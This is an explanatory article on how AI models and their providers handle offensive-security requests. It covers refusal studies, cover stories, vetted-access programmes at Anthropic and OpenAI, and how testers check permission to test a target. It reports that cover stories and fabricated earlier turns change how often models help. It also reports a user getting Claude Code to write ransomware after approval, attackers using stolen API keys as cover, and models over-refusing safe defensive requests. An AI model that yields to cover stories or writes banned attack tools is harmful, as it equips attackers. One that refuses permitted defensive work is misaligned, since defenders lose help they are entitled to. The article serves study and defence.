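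None of the models was good at separating safe proofs of concept from risky ones, and Opus 4.8 refused the safe ones more often than the risky ones. Each model's overall score was the share of safe requests it answered plus the share of risky requests it refused, minus 1. A fixed rule of answering every request for analysis and refusing everything else would score 0.733. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724.

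Across the seven closed models, provider filters caused 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals (99.5%). The researchers counted an exchange as refused if a filter stopped it or switched the user to a weaker model. Persuading the model itself would therefore usually have gained a user nothing. The same filters can keep defenders from getting help in an emergency, as happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

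Some filters acted on little more than the request. With GPT-6 Astra, 863 of the 865 refusals came immediately, whereas Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens, or pieces of text, before a refusal. A later refusal can be based on more evidence than the user's opening words, but it can also come too late. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced a working proof of concept or exploit before the refusal.

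### The same tasks with four cover stories

Saebo and colleagues then tested stated purposes directly. They gave five models 50 of the tasks, both without an introduction and with each of four introductions. The introductions described the user as a student doing a lab assignment, a member of the software's own security team, a penetration tester with a client's written authorisation, or a researcher measuring what models can do.

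Three of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, barely changed. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 4.8, every refusal in the main test had come from the provider's filter, which probably gave the introduction little weight. DeepSeek had almost no refusals for the introduction to reduce.

Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without an introduction, but it answered fewer safe requests when there was one. It answered 39 of the 73 safe requests (53.4%) without an introduction and between 27 and 37 of them (37.0% to 50.7%) with one.

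GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests when they came with an introduction. It refused 42 of 77 (54.5%) without one and between 16 and 39 (20.8% to 50.6%) with one.

The researchers ran each model once per condition and reported no error bars. A change of two or three requests could easily be chance, but a fall from 42 refusals to 16 is hard to explain that way. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.6 Terra got better at telling safe requests from risky ones when the requests included a reason.

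### Claims that look like paperwork

Agents seem to respond well to claims that resemble the documents for a real security test. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, asked eight models to test web pages that appeared to belong to real government, healthcare, power and transport sites. The researchers had made the vulnerable pages and displayed them within the real sites. Their requests set out a scope and rules of engagement, and gave the agent the role of a security researcher.

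Each of the eight models attempted 20 tasks five times. Six refused 5% of the time or less, while GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time and GPT-5.1 Codex 21%. The six that rarely refused could often identify a live site. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.5 the first page it had fetched and asked what kind of site it was, it identified a live site 85% of the time, yet it had refused none of the tasks.

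Jones and colleagues also asked the models why they had helped, and the scope and rules of engagement were among the most common reasons. In a harder set of tasks, where the agents only had to examine a real site and plan a test, 69% of the explanations mentioned a defensive purpose that the prompt had never stated. Because the models gave these explanations afterward, they are weak evidence of what made the models comply. The reported results also don't separate the effect of the formal wording from that of the realistic pages.

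In a separate example, Anthropic's Claude Code turned down a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer because it couldn't verify the claim. A user can invent the scope of a security test as easily as a job title. Jones and colleagues similarly point out that users can forge the documents some models ask for. They suggest that agents examine the target before deciding whether to help, and that they always refuse to attack systems in the four sectors used in the test.

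### Earlier turns in the conversation

A model may also answer an identically worded request differently depending on what came before it. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, collected 150 real questions from a public security forum. Specialists rated 50 as benign, 50 as ambiguous and 50 as high-risk, based on the capability each person wanted. They recorded phrases such as "my server" as unverified claims. One person said they were testing their own website but wanted a way around its limit on login attempts, and the specialists rated the question high-risk.

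The researchers gave the questions to eight models and recorded whether each model refused, gave limited help, helped fully, or never answered because the provider blocked the request. Counting only the models' own refusals would miss these blocks, which matter a good deal for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused none of the 50 ambiguous questions when asked them directly, but its provider blocked ten.

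In one experiment, Yang and colleagues preceded each ambiguous question with a fabricated conversation in which the assistant had already refused or accepted the same request twice. The models helped fully in 75.3% of cases with no earlier conversation, 57.8% after the refusals and 81.0% after the acceptances. In a smaller test, the models helped more after the assistant had accepted an unrelated request about resetting a password than after it had refused the question itself.

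Another experiment led up to the final request in steps, from an explanation to a limited proof of concept. Full help fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. The GTG-1002 attackers had succeeded in splitting up their work, but they gave the steps to separate copies of Claude, while these models could see all the steps in one conversation. Some of the new refusals referred to the earlier turns. The models also helped with fewer benign questions, 180 of 200 instead of 199, so better detection of attacks doesn't fully explain the drop.

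Yang and colleagues' results show that testing a claim in a fresh conversation may not predict its effect in a long one. Their study never varied the stated purpose, so it doesn't show how much a claim affects a model's decision to help. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the labelling, including of its own answers, but three specialists reviewed 200 of the labels and confirmed all 200.

### Scoring what the user asked for

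*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which tests models for their developers, gives each conversation two separate scores. Graders first score how harmful the request is, based on the prompt alone. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. Claiming to be a penetration tester does not count in a user's favor, because graders score what the user asked for.

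In September 2026, the company ran 1,849 misuse prompts against six models. Another language model counted an answer as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst, an open-weight model, gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

These figures show that a model can resist cover stories almost completely, at least in a single message. But a model that refused everything would also score zero, so the figures don't measure whether defenders' legitimate requests get refused too. Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They test for it by writing four versions of a request on the same topic and checking whether the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

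Their scoring also shows how hard it is to keep claims out of a content rule. They rate a working scanner as a medium problem if the user asked to check their own code and as a critical one if the user named a target. A named target is part of the task, but "my own code" is a claim of ownership that an attacker can also make about stolen code.

### Why the studies disagree

In the competition data, a claim of permission was associated with more refusals. With such a claim, GPT-5.6 Terra refused less often, Opus 5.5 helped less, and three other models showed no clear change. Jones and colleagues credit a claim of permission with getting most of their agents to comply. The studies measured different things, and several of the differences matter.

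A stated purpose can change the outcome only if something in the system responds to it. It will do little where a filter ignores it or where the model helps nearly everyone anyway. A result of "no effect" can therefore come from a strict safeguard or from almost no safeguard.

Saebo and colleagues' test is better evidence of what a claim does than the competition is, even with one run per model, because they put the same introductions on the same tasks. Students in the competition chose when to mention their permission, and they may have done so mainly when they knew a request looked bad. The models could then have refused because of the request rather than the claim.

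The claims ranged from a passing mention of a "blue team" to a formal scope with rules of engagement. A detailed account may make a model more likely to help, while a keyword alone may make it more likely to refuse, but none of these studies varied only the amount of detail. The models also span more than two years of development. Age can't fully explain the different results, though, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra responded differently to the same introductions.

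Whether a claim helps probably varies from system to system. A provider has to test its own model and filter together, with both safe and risky requests, and repeat the test when the model or filter changes.

### What a claim does to the odds

Simple arithmetic shows how a stated purpose should affect a model's decision to help, whatever effect it has on today's models. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider receives 1,000,000 security requests, each from a different person, and 5,000 are malicious. The malicious share is 0.5%, or one attacker for every 199 defenders.

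Evidence about the user changes these odds according to how much more common it is in one group than in the other:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of attackers who have it ÷ share of defenders who have it)

Suppose 60% of attackers and 60% of defenders state a good purpose. The provider hears it from 3,000 attackers and 597,000 defenders, so attackers are still 0.5% of the people who state one. That share stays the same whenever both groups state a good purpose at the same rate. When a claim is easy to make, the two rates tend to become equal, because attackers will start making it as soon as they learn that it works.

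The claim could even count against the user. If 80% of attackers but only 20% of defenders gave a reassuring purpose, about 2% of the people who gave one would be malicious. That would justify some suspicion of the kind that Campbell and colleagues think models may have learned, but about 49 out of 50 people who made the claim would still be honest.

Now suppose 90% of defenders hold a credential that only 5% of attackers manage to get. The holders are 895,500 defenders and 250 attackers, so the malicious share among them falls to about 0.03%. If the provider serves only holders, it keeps out 4,750 attackers and 99,500 defenders, or about 21 defenders for each attacker. The credential is useful only because it is much harder for attackers to get than for defenders, so if attackers could easily buy or steal it, it would be no better as evidence than a purpose stated in the prompt.

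Whether to answer depends on the stakes as well as the odds, and the content of the request determines the stakes. Suppose an answer does one unit of good when a defender gets it. If it does 10 units of harm when an attacker gets it, the provider should answer everyone, with or without the credential. If it does 1,000 units of harm, the provider should answer only credential holders, because there are 3,582 defenders for each attacker among holders but only 199 among everyone who asks. At 10,000 units, it should refuse holders too.

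## Checking who is asking

A provider that can't rely on what users write about themselves can ask for evidence that is harder to fake. Anthropic and OpenAI both run vetted access programmes, which relax a model's cyber restrictions for users whose identity and work the company has checked. Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. Applicants to either programme show who they are at the start, and the company then relaxes the restrictions on requests from their account until it withdraws approval.

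### Applying to Anthropic

Suppose the firm that tests the clinic's booking site wants Claude to write exploits. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as revised on 6 October, an administrator applies once for the whole firm, from the account its testers will use. She needs a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. She also gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, describes its work, and chooses one of three tiers.

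| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests, red teaming, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
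| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The evidence depends on the tier. For Defense Access, the firm passes the identity check, describes its work and attests that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request in place of a login. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs one of these in its own name:

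- authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
- a recent CVE credit, which names the firm as the finder of a flaw
- a testing accreditation, such as CREST or the British government's CHECK scheme

A smaller firm with none of these can still qualify if it registered at least a year ago, has public information about its testing services and employs at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also provide a client reference, a redacted report or a similar document from the past twelve months.

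An organisation's own red team must supply different evidence. It must show that its employer runs a serious security programme, for example with a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It must also name its leader and supply certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Finally, it must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

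Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews applications with the US government. The team has to show that it is authorized to test these systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But for other requirements, including background checks on staff and advance approval of each test, it asks the organisation only to attest or confirm that it meets them. A registered company risks more by lying than an anonymous user does, so its statements are more credible, but nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

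The four proofs for testing firms also differ in how hard they are to get. A CVE credit may take only one good discovery, which a capable attacker could make.

### What approval doesn't cover

Approval for Red Team Access would not yet let the firm use Claude on the clinic's website. The basic approval covers an organisation's own code, products and systems, and independent bug bounty research. Work for clients needs a second application for each service the firm sells. In the service a testing firm would usually offer, its own staff operate Claude, and the clinic can't prompt the model and receives only finished reports that staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, but not yet for any product that lets customers prompt the model.

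Even this second approval covers a type of service, and Anthropic doesn't ask the firm to register each client. An approved firm could still use Claude against a company that was never its client.

Some activities are off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage, and mass destruction of data or devices. Anthropic also bans requests that state a malicious intent, but people can avoid this ban by hiding their intent.

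Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data to watch for misuse. By default, the programme also requires people to review what automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without data retention. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days and keeps any lower tier already granted.

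Anthropic can reject an applicant for reasons other than doubts about its honesty. In an earlier version of the October rules, Anthropic listed, for example, the risk that somebody could compel an organisation to hand over its access. It also said it was more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

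### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) offered individuals fewer blocks on their security work if they verified their identity, and invited some researchers and teams to express interest in more permissive models. In April, the company added tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. In August, it reorganised the programme again into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*.

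Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Red adds penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI accepts only organisations for Red, with a few exceptions. Members of Blue get fewer refusals on several general models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval.

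An individual who wants Blue has to secure their account before proving who they are. OpenAI requires a paid plan and at least two secure ways to sign in, one of them a physical security key. Once the user turns on the required settings, OpenAI no longer accepts a password or a code sent by email or text message. The company Persona then checks the user's identity. This check includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the user's device, and it may turn down a user who has completed every step.

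The physical key holds a passkey, a login credential that cannot be copied to another device. Biometric Update explains that the identity check links a person to the account once, while the key protects each later login. OpenAI first announced the hardware rule for 1 September 2026 but gave existing members until 1 October to comply.

Organisations follow a separate process and accept OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which makes them responsible for everything anyone does with their approved credentials and requires them to report suspected misuse at once. If somebody uses those credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs. False information on the application counts as a serious breach, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

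Individuals can lose access without doing anything harmful. OpenAI may revoke approval if a member turns off the security settings or no longer has a qualifying key. A member who fixes the problem still has to apply again and repeat the identity check to regain access. Support staff cannot override a failed verification or say which check the applicant failed.

### The same request at different levels of access

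OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what approval changes. A user asks for a proof of concept, including an exploit, for a publicly known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 service blocks the request or offers a defensive alternative, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asks for a test against a live target, GPT-5.5 with trusted access offers only a defensive check, but GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a program for attacking the target and tries it on a local test server.

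In the versions OpenAI published, neither request mentions permission. The answers differ because of the account and the model it can access, so an attacker can't get a better one by adding a cover story. But anyone who takes over the more trusted account can get the more dangerous answer without a cover story.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would have to be surer of who the user is, what they are targeting and whether they have permission for the work before extending access further. An identity check does little to establish the last two.

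### Evidence, speed and reach

Anthropic publishes more detail than OpenAI about what counts as proof, so a testing firm can tell roughly from the list whether it qualifies for Red Team Access. OpenAI says it may ask about an organisation's security capabilities and intended work, and that it also weighs the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field. That last factor is hard for an applicant to prove or for an outsider to check.

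Anthropic also publishes target times for its decisions, while OpenAI's overview of its programme gives none. But a reviewer with two days can confirm that a passport and a company registration are genuine without learning much about how an applicant behaves. The target for Red Team Access is longer, which fits the greater harm an approved attacker could do with it.

In April, OpenAI said it was extending its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). But since October, Anthropic has let individuals approved for Defense Access use current Mythos models with relaxed safeguards, while individuals with OpenAI's Blue tier get standard safeguards on GPT-6.2. Neither company lets an individual apply for the tier meant for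 penetration testing.

Anthropic and OpenAI also treat client work differently. Anthropic requires separate approval for it. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use and forbids members to extend it to customers, but lets them test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation. A testing firm might reasonably conclude that its own staff may use Daybreak on a client's site as long as the client never uses the model itself, but it would be wise to ask OpenAI first.

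### What each check proves

| Check | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photo ID and live selfie | A real person with this name completed the check | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Business registration | The firm exists | What work it does, and for whom |
| Accreditation, certificate or CVE credit | The holder has a record of security work | What the holder does with other flaws |
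| Hardware key | Somebody with the key logged in | Why they want help today |
| Attested security controls | The organisation has put its name to a statement | Whether the statement is true |

A tester could pass every one of these checks and, a day later, ask for an exploit against a nearby clinic. Her passport and certificates would still be valid, because they only establish who she is and what she has done. The provider needs other evidence to determine the purpose of her request.

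Verification can still reduce misuse by people who would pass it. A tester who attacks the neighbouring clinic from a verified account has left her name with the provider, and if the provider bans her, she can't return just by opening an account with a new email address. This deters people who have a career to lose, but it will do much less to deter someone whose government protects them or who is using another person's identity.

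Skill is especially weak evidence of purpose, because good attackers have it too. Anthropic traced an espionage operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. Two of them were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another, QiAnXin. The group targeted about fifty organisations and took personal data on students from an education-technology company. It also found previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab.

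Anthropic does not say that anyone in the group had vetted access or applied for it, so the case does not show that the programme failed. But it does show that an attacker can have a real record of security work. A former intern could truthfully list an employer, relevant training and technical discoveries. A firm's accreditation is better evidence when the issuing body can revoke it for misconduct, because the firm then has a reason to behave.

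### When somebody else uses the identity

A genuine check can also lead the provider to the wrong person. Anthropic describes attackers who stole its customers' API keys and used them for their own work. Besides selling the keys or saving on computing costs, the thieves gained what Anthropic calls "cover", because their activity appeared to come from the key's owner. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties deliberately mixed their own traffic with the key owners' traffic.

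Someone who steals a key from a user with vetted access might also get that user's relaxed safeguards. Anthropic doesn't report that this has happened, but it says some groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. The extortionist who attacked about thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed.

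The seven-day limit on keys in Anthropic's programme partly addresses key theft. A thief could not have used a key for three weeks if it expired within one, although an intruder who was still inside the owner's systems could have stolen the replacement. Members of the two upper tiers must already turn off API keys in Anthropic's developer console. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys for Defense Access either, and it recommends that programs use short-lived credentials instead. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered, so a stolen key should not work from the thief's own machine.

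OpenAI's terms make customers responsible to the company for whatever is done with their credentials, even if the credentials were stolen. This gives customers a good reason to guard them. But an investigator still can't assume that the customer whose credentials were used in an attack carried it out.

Attackers can intercept the identity check itself. According to Anthropic, the same extortionist sent victims to websites that imitated identity verification pages. Victims completed a real check through these sites while the attacker captured their documents and the verified session. Anthropic does not say that the attacker used this method to get vetted access to an AI model.

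A hardware key should make it much harder to steal a login this way, because the credential stays on the device. It can't correct an identity check that linked the account to the wrong person. It also doesn't help much once an attacker controls a computer where the real owner has already logged in.

### What one approved account could still obtain

The security practitioner Graham Helton applied to Anthropic's programme in April 2026, when it had a single level of access. Helton (2026) recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Claude Code had blocked a question about new settings in Git, the software programmers use to track changes. Anthropic approved the account for dual-use work a few days after Helton applied, but warned that some things, such as writing ransomware, would stay blocked. Helton then got Claude Code, running Opus 4.7,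 to write ransomware.

Helton concluded that the ban was "more of a suggestion" and that the verification had not been very robust. Anthropic later restated the ban in its description of the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, which lists ransomware development among the activities that stay blocked whatever an account's status.

Helton's test shows that the block failed at least once. It doesn't show that approval caused the failure, because Helton doesn't report trying the same request from an unapproved account. The post also includes a screenshot rather than a working program that readers could assess. Anthropic has since replaced the single level with three tiers and introduced newer models, so the result may not hold today. After approving an account for some activities, a provider should check that the others are still blocked, which is easy to do.

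Helton compares the programme to know-your-customer rules for banks. Banks identify each customer, learn what their normal activity looks like, and examine risky customers more closely. Anthropic similarly checks users' identities, monitors their activity, and gives offensive work extra review. Helton wonders whether the purpose is safety or protection from lawsuits, since US law made banks answerable for what criminals did with their accounts. It could be both, but a company worried mainly about liability might collect passports and pay less attention to what users do once approved.

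OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside other safeguards.

### Who should decide who gets access

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues that a capability useful for both attack and defence can't be rated by looking at the model alone, because the danger depends partly on who is using it. A provider that can tell a clinic's security tester from a thief, even some of the time, can give the tester more help without giving the thief more.

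OpenAI also argues against picking a small group of trusted defenders. It wants objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it can increasingly automate, and says it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reports that the company thinks defenders need to get these tools faster than attackers can adapt. Attackers also target small hospitals, and a programme for forty large organisations protects those hospitals only if the organisations' discoveries reach the software the hospitals use.

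Anthropic started small, arguing that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release. If one approved attacker can do great damage, each additional member adds to the risk, and checking forty organisations thoroughly is easier than checking thousands of people. Anthropic has since moved towards wider access, and in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) it announced plans to expand the verification programme, along with a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

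The software developer Simon Willison (2026) doubted that the two approaches were as different as OpenAI suggested, because users could verify themselves with a photo of an ID but still had to fill in a separate application for the best security tools. His objection has held up well, since OpenAI now has an automated check for individuals and a discretionary review for the tier that permits attacks.

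Much of the burden of these checks falls on independent researchers. A bug bounty hunter may write exploits as skilfully as the staff of an accredited firm, but can't apply for either company's middle or upper offensive tier without an organisation. Some have trouble getting into even the basic tier. On OpenAI's user forum, Alenezi described being a certified bounty hunter whose passport check kept failing, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another user reported passing the identity check but still being refused, although Anthropic's programme had verified the same person instantly.

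Others gained access and lost it. A user in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* had Daybreak Blue for one day before OpenAI withdrew it without explanation. OpenAI has admitted that a technical problem in its verification process led it to remove access from some Blue accounts. It apologised and asked those users to apply again, but hasn't said what the problem was or how many people it affected. These complaints show that an applicant can fail without learning why, which makes a mistake hard to correct. We can't tell from them how often honest applicants fail, since people post on a support forum because something went wrong.

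Applicants give up some privacy as well. They hand over a government ID and sometimes an image of their face, and they usually let the provider keep a record of their work. A tester's record may include weaknesses in a client's systems that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which would help large customers more than individuals. Providers need the records, though, because without them they would have trouble noticing when an approved user starts attacking people.

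Another objection concerns the power this gives AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes them as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A security firm that is refused access could be at a disadvantage against a firm competing for the same clients. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the right to withdraw access at their discretion. A published list of accepted evidence limits that discretion somewhat, and an independent appeal would limit it more.

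Governments can also override the companies' choices. On 12 June 2026, the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic paused both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* reports that the company said it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. Two weeks later, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic eventually restored Fable 5. A passport check would have confirmed one person's nationality, but approving an organisation doesn't confirm the nationality of every employee who uses its account.

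An attacker can avoid all of these checks by downloading an open-weight model. OpenAI expected this when it launched its programme and gave it as a reason to get its own tools to defenders early. The open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused almost nothing and could still do many of the risky tasks. When such models are capable enough for an attack, vetting takes up honest applicants' time and reduces their privacy but does little to hinder the attacker. Vetting is more useful when a restricted model can do something the open ones can't, but only for as long as that lead lasts.

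## Checking permission to test a particular target

Even a tester who has passed every identity check needs permission for each system she tests, and only someone with authority over that system can give it.

A signed permission can come from someone who wasn't entitled to give it. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies arrested two testers from the security company Coalfire inside the courthouse of Dallas County, Iowa. The state's judicial branch had hired them to try to break in, and they carried a letter to prove it. But the county owned the building, and the sheriff maintained that the state couldn't authorise anyone to break into it. The testers spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020.

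### The documents and who signs them

A commissioned test usually relies on the first three documents below, which some firms combine into one. The other two are for outsiders the owner has never met.

| Document | Who signs or issues it | What it covers | What it can leave out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation letter | Someone on the owner's side with authority over the systems | Who may test which systems, and when | Systems that belong to somebody else |
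| Statement of work | The client and the testing firm | The service, price, timetable and reports | Whether the person who signed controls the systems |
| Rules of engagement | Both, usually through their technical leads | Permitted methods, forbidden actions, emergency contacts | Targets, if they are only in another document |
| Bug bounty policy | The owner publishes it; researchers accept it by taking part | What any eligible stranger may test and report | Private arrangements with one tester |
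| Safe-harbour clause | The owner, usually within its disclosure or bounty policy | A promise not to take legal action against people who follow the policy | Claims by anyone else |

A purchasing manager at the clinic may be able to sign the statement of work because she can commit the clinic's money, but that doesn't give her authority over the booking server. The authorisation letter should come from someone who could order the server switched off, and it should include a phone number for a person who can stop the test.

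In a bounty programme, researchers have to work out what they may test from the published terms, which can allow less than they seem to. CodeAI's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* applies to everything the organisation owns, operates or maintains, but researchers may actively test only the targets listed in its brief on Bugcrowd. They may report a suspected flaw in anything else, but they need written authorisation before testing it.

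The safe-harbour clause is even narrower. Nordic Institute's *Safe Harbor* uses standard wording from the disclose.io project. This wording describes research under the policy as lawful and waives conflicting restrictions in the institute's usage policy. If a third party sues a researcher, the institute promises only to make it known that the researcher complied. It could hardly promise more, since it can't waive another company's right to sue.

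### Checking that the permission is real

An attacker can forge a permission letter about as easily as a cover story, so a model provider or testing platform that relies on such letters needs evidence from outside the document. A common method is to make the applicant prove control of the target, which someone who has only copied the owner's letterhead can't do. The platform issues a random string of characters, the applicant publishes it in the domain's DNS settings or in a file on the website, and the platform checks that it is there.

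A similar check works for cloud accounts. When applicants use Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic has them run a command that confirms they administer the account. Anthropic does this to decide where to turn on their access, but a testing platform could use the same method to confirm that a user administers the target account.

Proof of control doesn't establish authority to approve a test. An intruder who has taken over the clinic's website can publish the string, and so can a junior web designer whom nobody asked to arrange a test. A DNS entry also shows control only of the name, not of the machine it points to, which may belong to a supplier.

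Calling the owner back covers some of these cases. The platform finds a contact for the clinic without using anything in the letter, asks for the person who signed it, and reads out the targets and dates. Many organisations publish a security contact in a file called security.txt at a standard address on their website. Anthropic's file, for instance, links to a reporting form and the company's disclosure policy, and expires on 31 December 2026. But if an intruder may control the site, the platform should use a phone number from another source, such as an old invoice or a public register.

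A call to confirm permission has to reach someone who knows about the test. During a red-team exercise, a help desk may honestly deny that any test is under way. The caller can also ruin the exercise by telling the wrong person about it. Each call delays work for a small firm with a new client every week, and some clients won't want an AI company to know they are being tested. A platform might therefore reserve these calls for requests to attack live systems and let users work freely on copies they run themselves.

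Permission also expires, so a platform should store the end date and refuse new work after it. The owner needs a way to cancel earlier. If a real intruder appears during a test, the clinic may want all test traffic to stop so that its staff can see what the intruder is doing. The platform can't learn this from a letter it checked earlier, so long tests need repeated checks. Public policies change too. For example, CodeAI has paused its paid programme but is still reviewing earlier Bugcrowd reports under the old terms. An investigator therefore needs the policy version that applied on the day of the test.

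Anthropic's programme leaves most of the checking of permission to the testing firm. A firm that wants to use Claude for clients must give Anthropic a security contact and the name of a company officer who signs off on the service. That officer can answer for the firm but can't consent on behalf of the organisation being tested.

### When another company runs the machine

If the clinic runs its booking site on a server on its own premises, the IT director's signature may be enough to authorize a test. If it rents the server from a cloud company, it controls the software but not the hardware, which other customers may share. Amazon Web Services and some other cloud companies give customers standing permission to test many of their rented systems, but restrict certain techniques, such as flooding a system with traffic. A tester working on a rented server therefore needs the clinic's letter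 and must also follow the cloud company's rules.

With software that a supplier runs for many customers, the clinic controls little more than its own account and settings. The supplier has to agree to any attack on its server, which could expose other clinics' patients. A page under the clinic's own domain may sit on the supplier's machine, so the web address doesn't always show who runs the server. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, "even where under an Anthropic domain", and tells researchers to follow the third party's own disclosure rules.

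### A supplier's server on the third day

Suppose a testing firm gives its AI agent this letter from an invented clinic:

> Linden Clinic authorises Harrow Testing to test the security of lindenclinic.example and linden-bookings.example from 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March to 6 p.m. on Friday 12 March 2027. Testers may not open a real patient's record, change or delete data, or flood the sites with traffic. Anyone who needs to stop the test can call the IT director, who has signed below.

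The platform has confirmed control of both domains and reached the IT director through the clinic's switchboard. On Wednesday, the agent reads a booking page's code and sees that the page sends each appointment to api.slotwell.example. The server's reply includes a version number, and the agent recognises that version as having a known flaw.

The server isn't on either of the named domains, so the agent shouldn't send it anything to test for the flaw. The date is fine, and checking for the flaw might not involve any of the three forbidden actions, but avoiding those actions doesn't give the agent permission to test servers outside the named domains. Nor does a link from a permitted site extend the permission to the server it leads to.

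The agent also has to recheck the tests it is running on the booking form. If the form passes malformed text to Slotwell, the agent could be attacking the supplier without contacting its server directly. The agent should pause those tests, but it can keep testing the parts of the clinic's sites that don't pass data to Slotwell.

The agent then reports to the human tester what it saw during permitted work: the address, the time and the version number. The tester tells the IT director, who says over the phone to go ahead. But the director can't authorize testing the server, because Slotwell runs it and stores appointments there for dozens of other clinics. Even if the letter had covered "all connected systems", the clinic couldn't have consented on Slotwell's behalf.

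Next, the tester looks for a public policy and finds that Slotwell accepts reports of suspected flaws but doesn't list this server as open for testing. She can report the version number now. Before testing the server, she needs written permission that states the targets, dates and limits, from someone at Slotwell with authority over it. She also needs to find out whether a cloud company's rules apply.

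Slotwell agrees on Friday evening and allows a test the following Monday. By then, the clinic's letter has expired. The agent may test Slotwell's server directly, within Slotwell's limits, but it needs a new letter from the clinic before it sends anything through the booking form. Harrow could have its tools block addresses outside the two domains, though somebody still has to notice when a permitted form sends data to a server the agent may not test.

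### What the law does with purpose and permission

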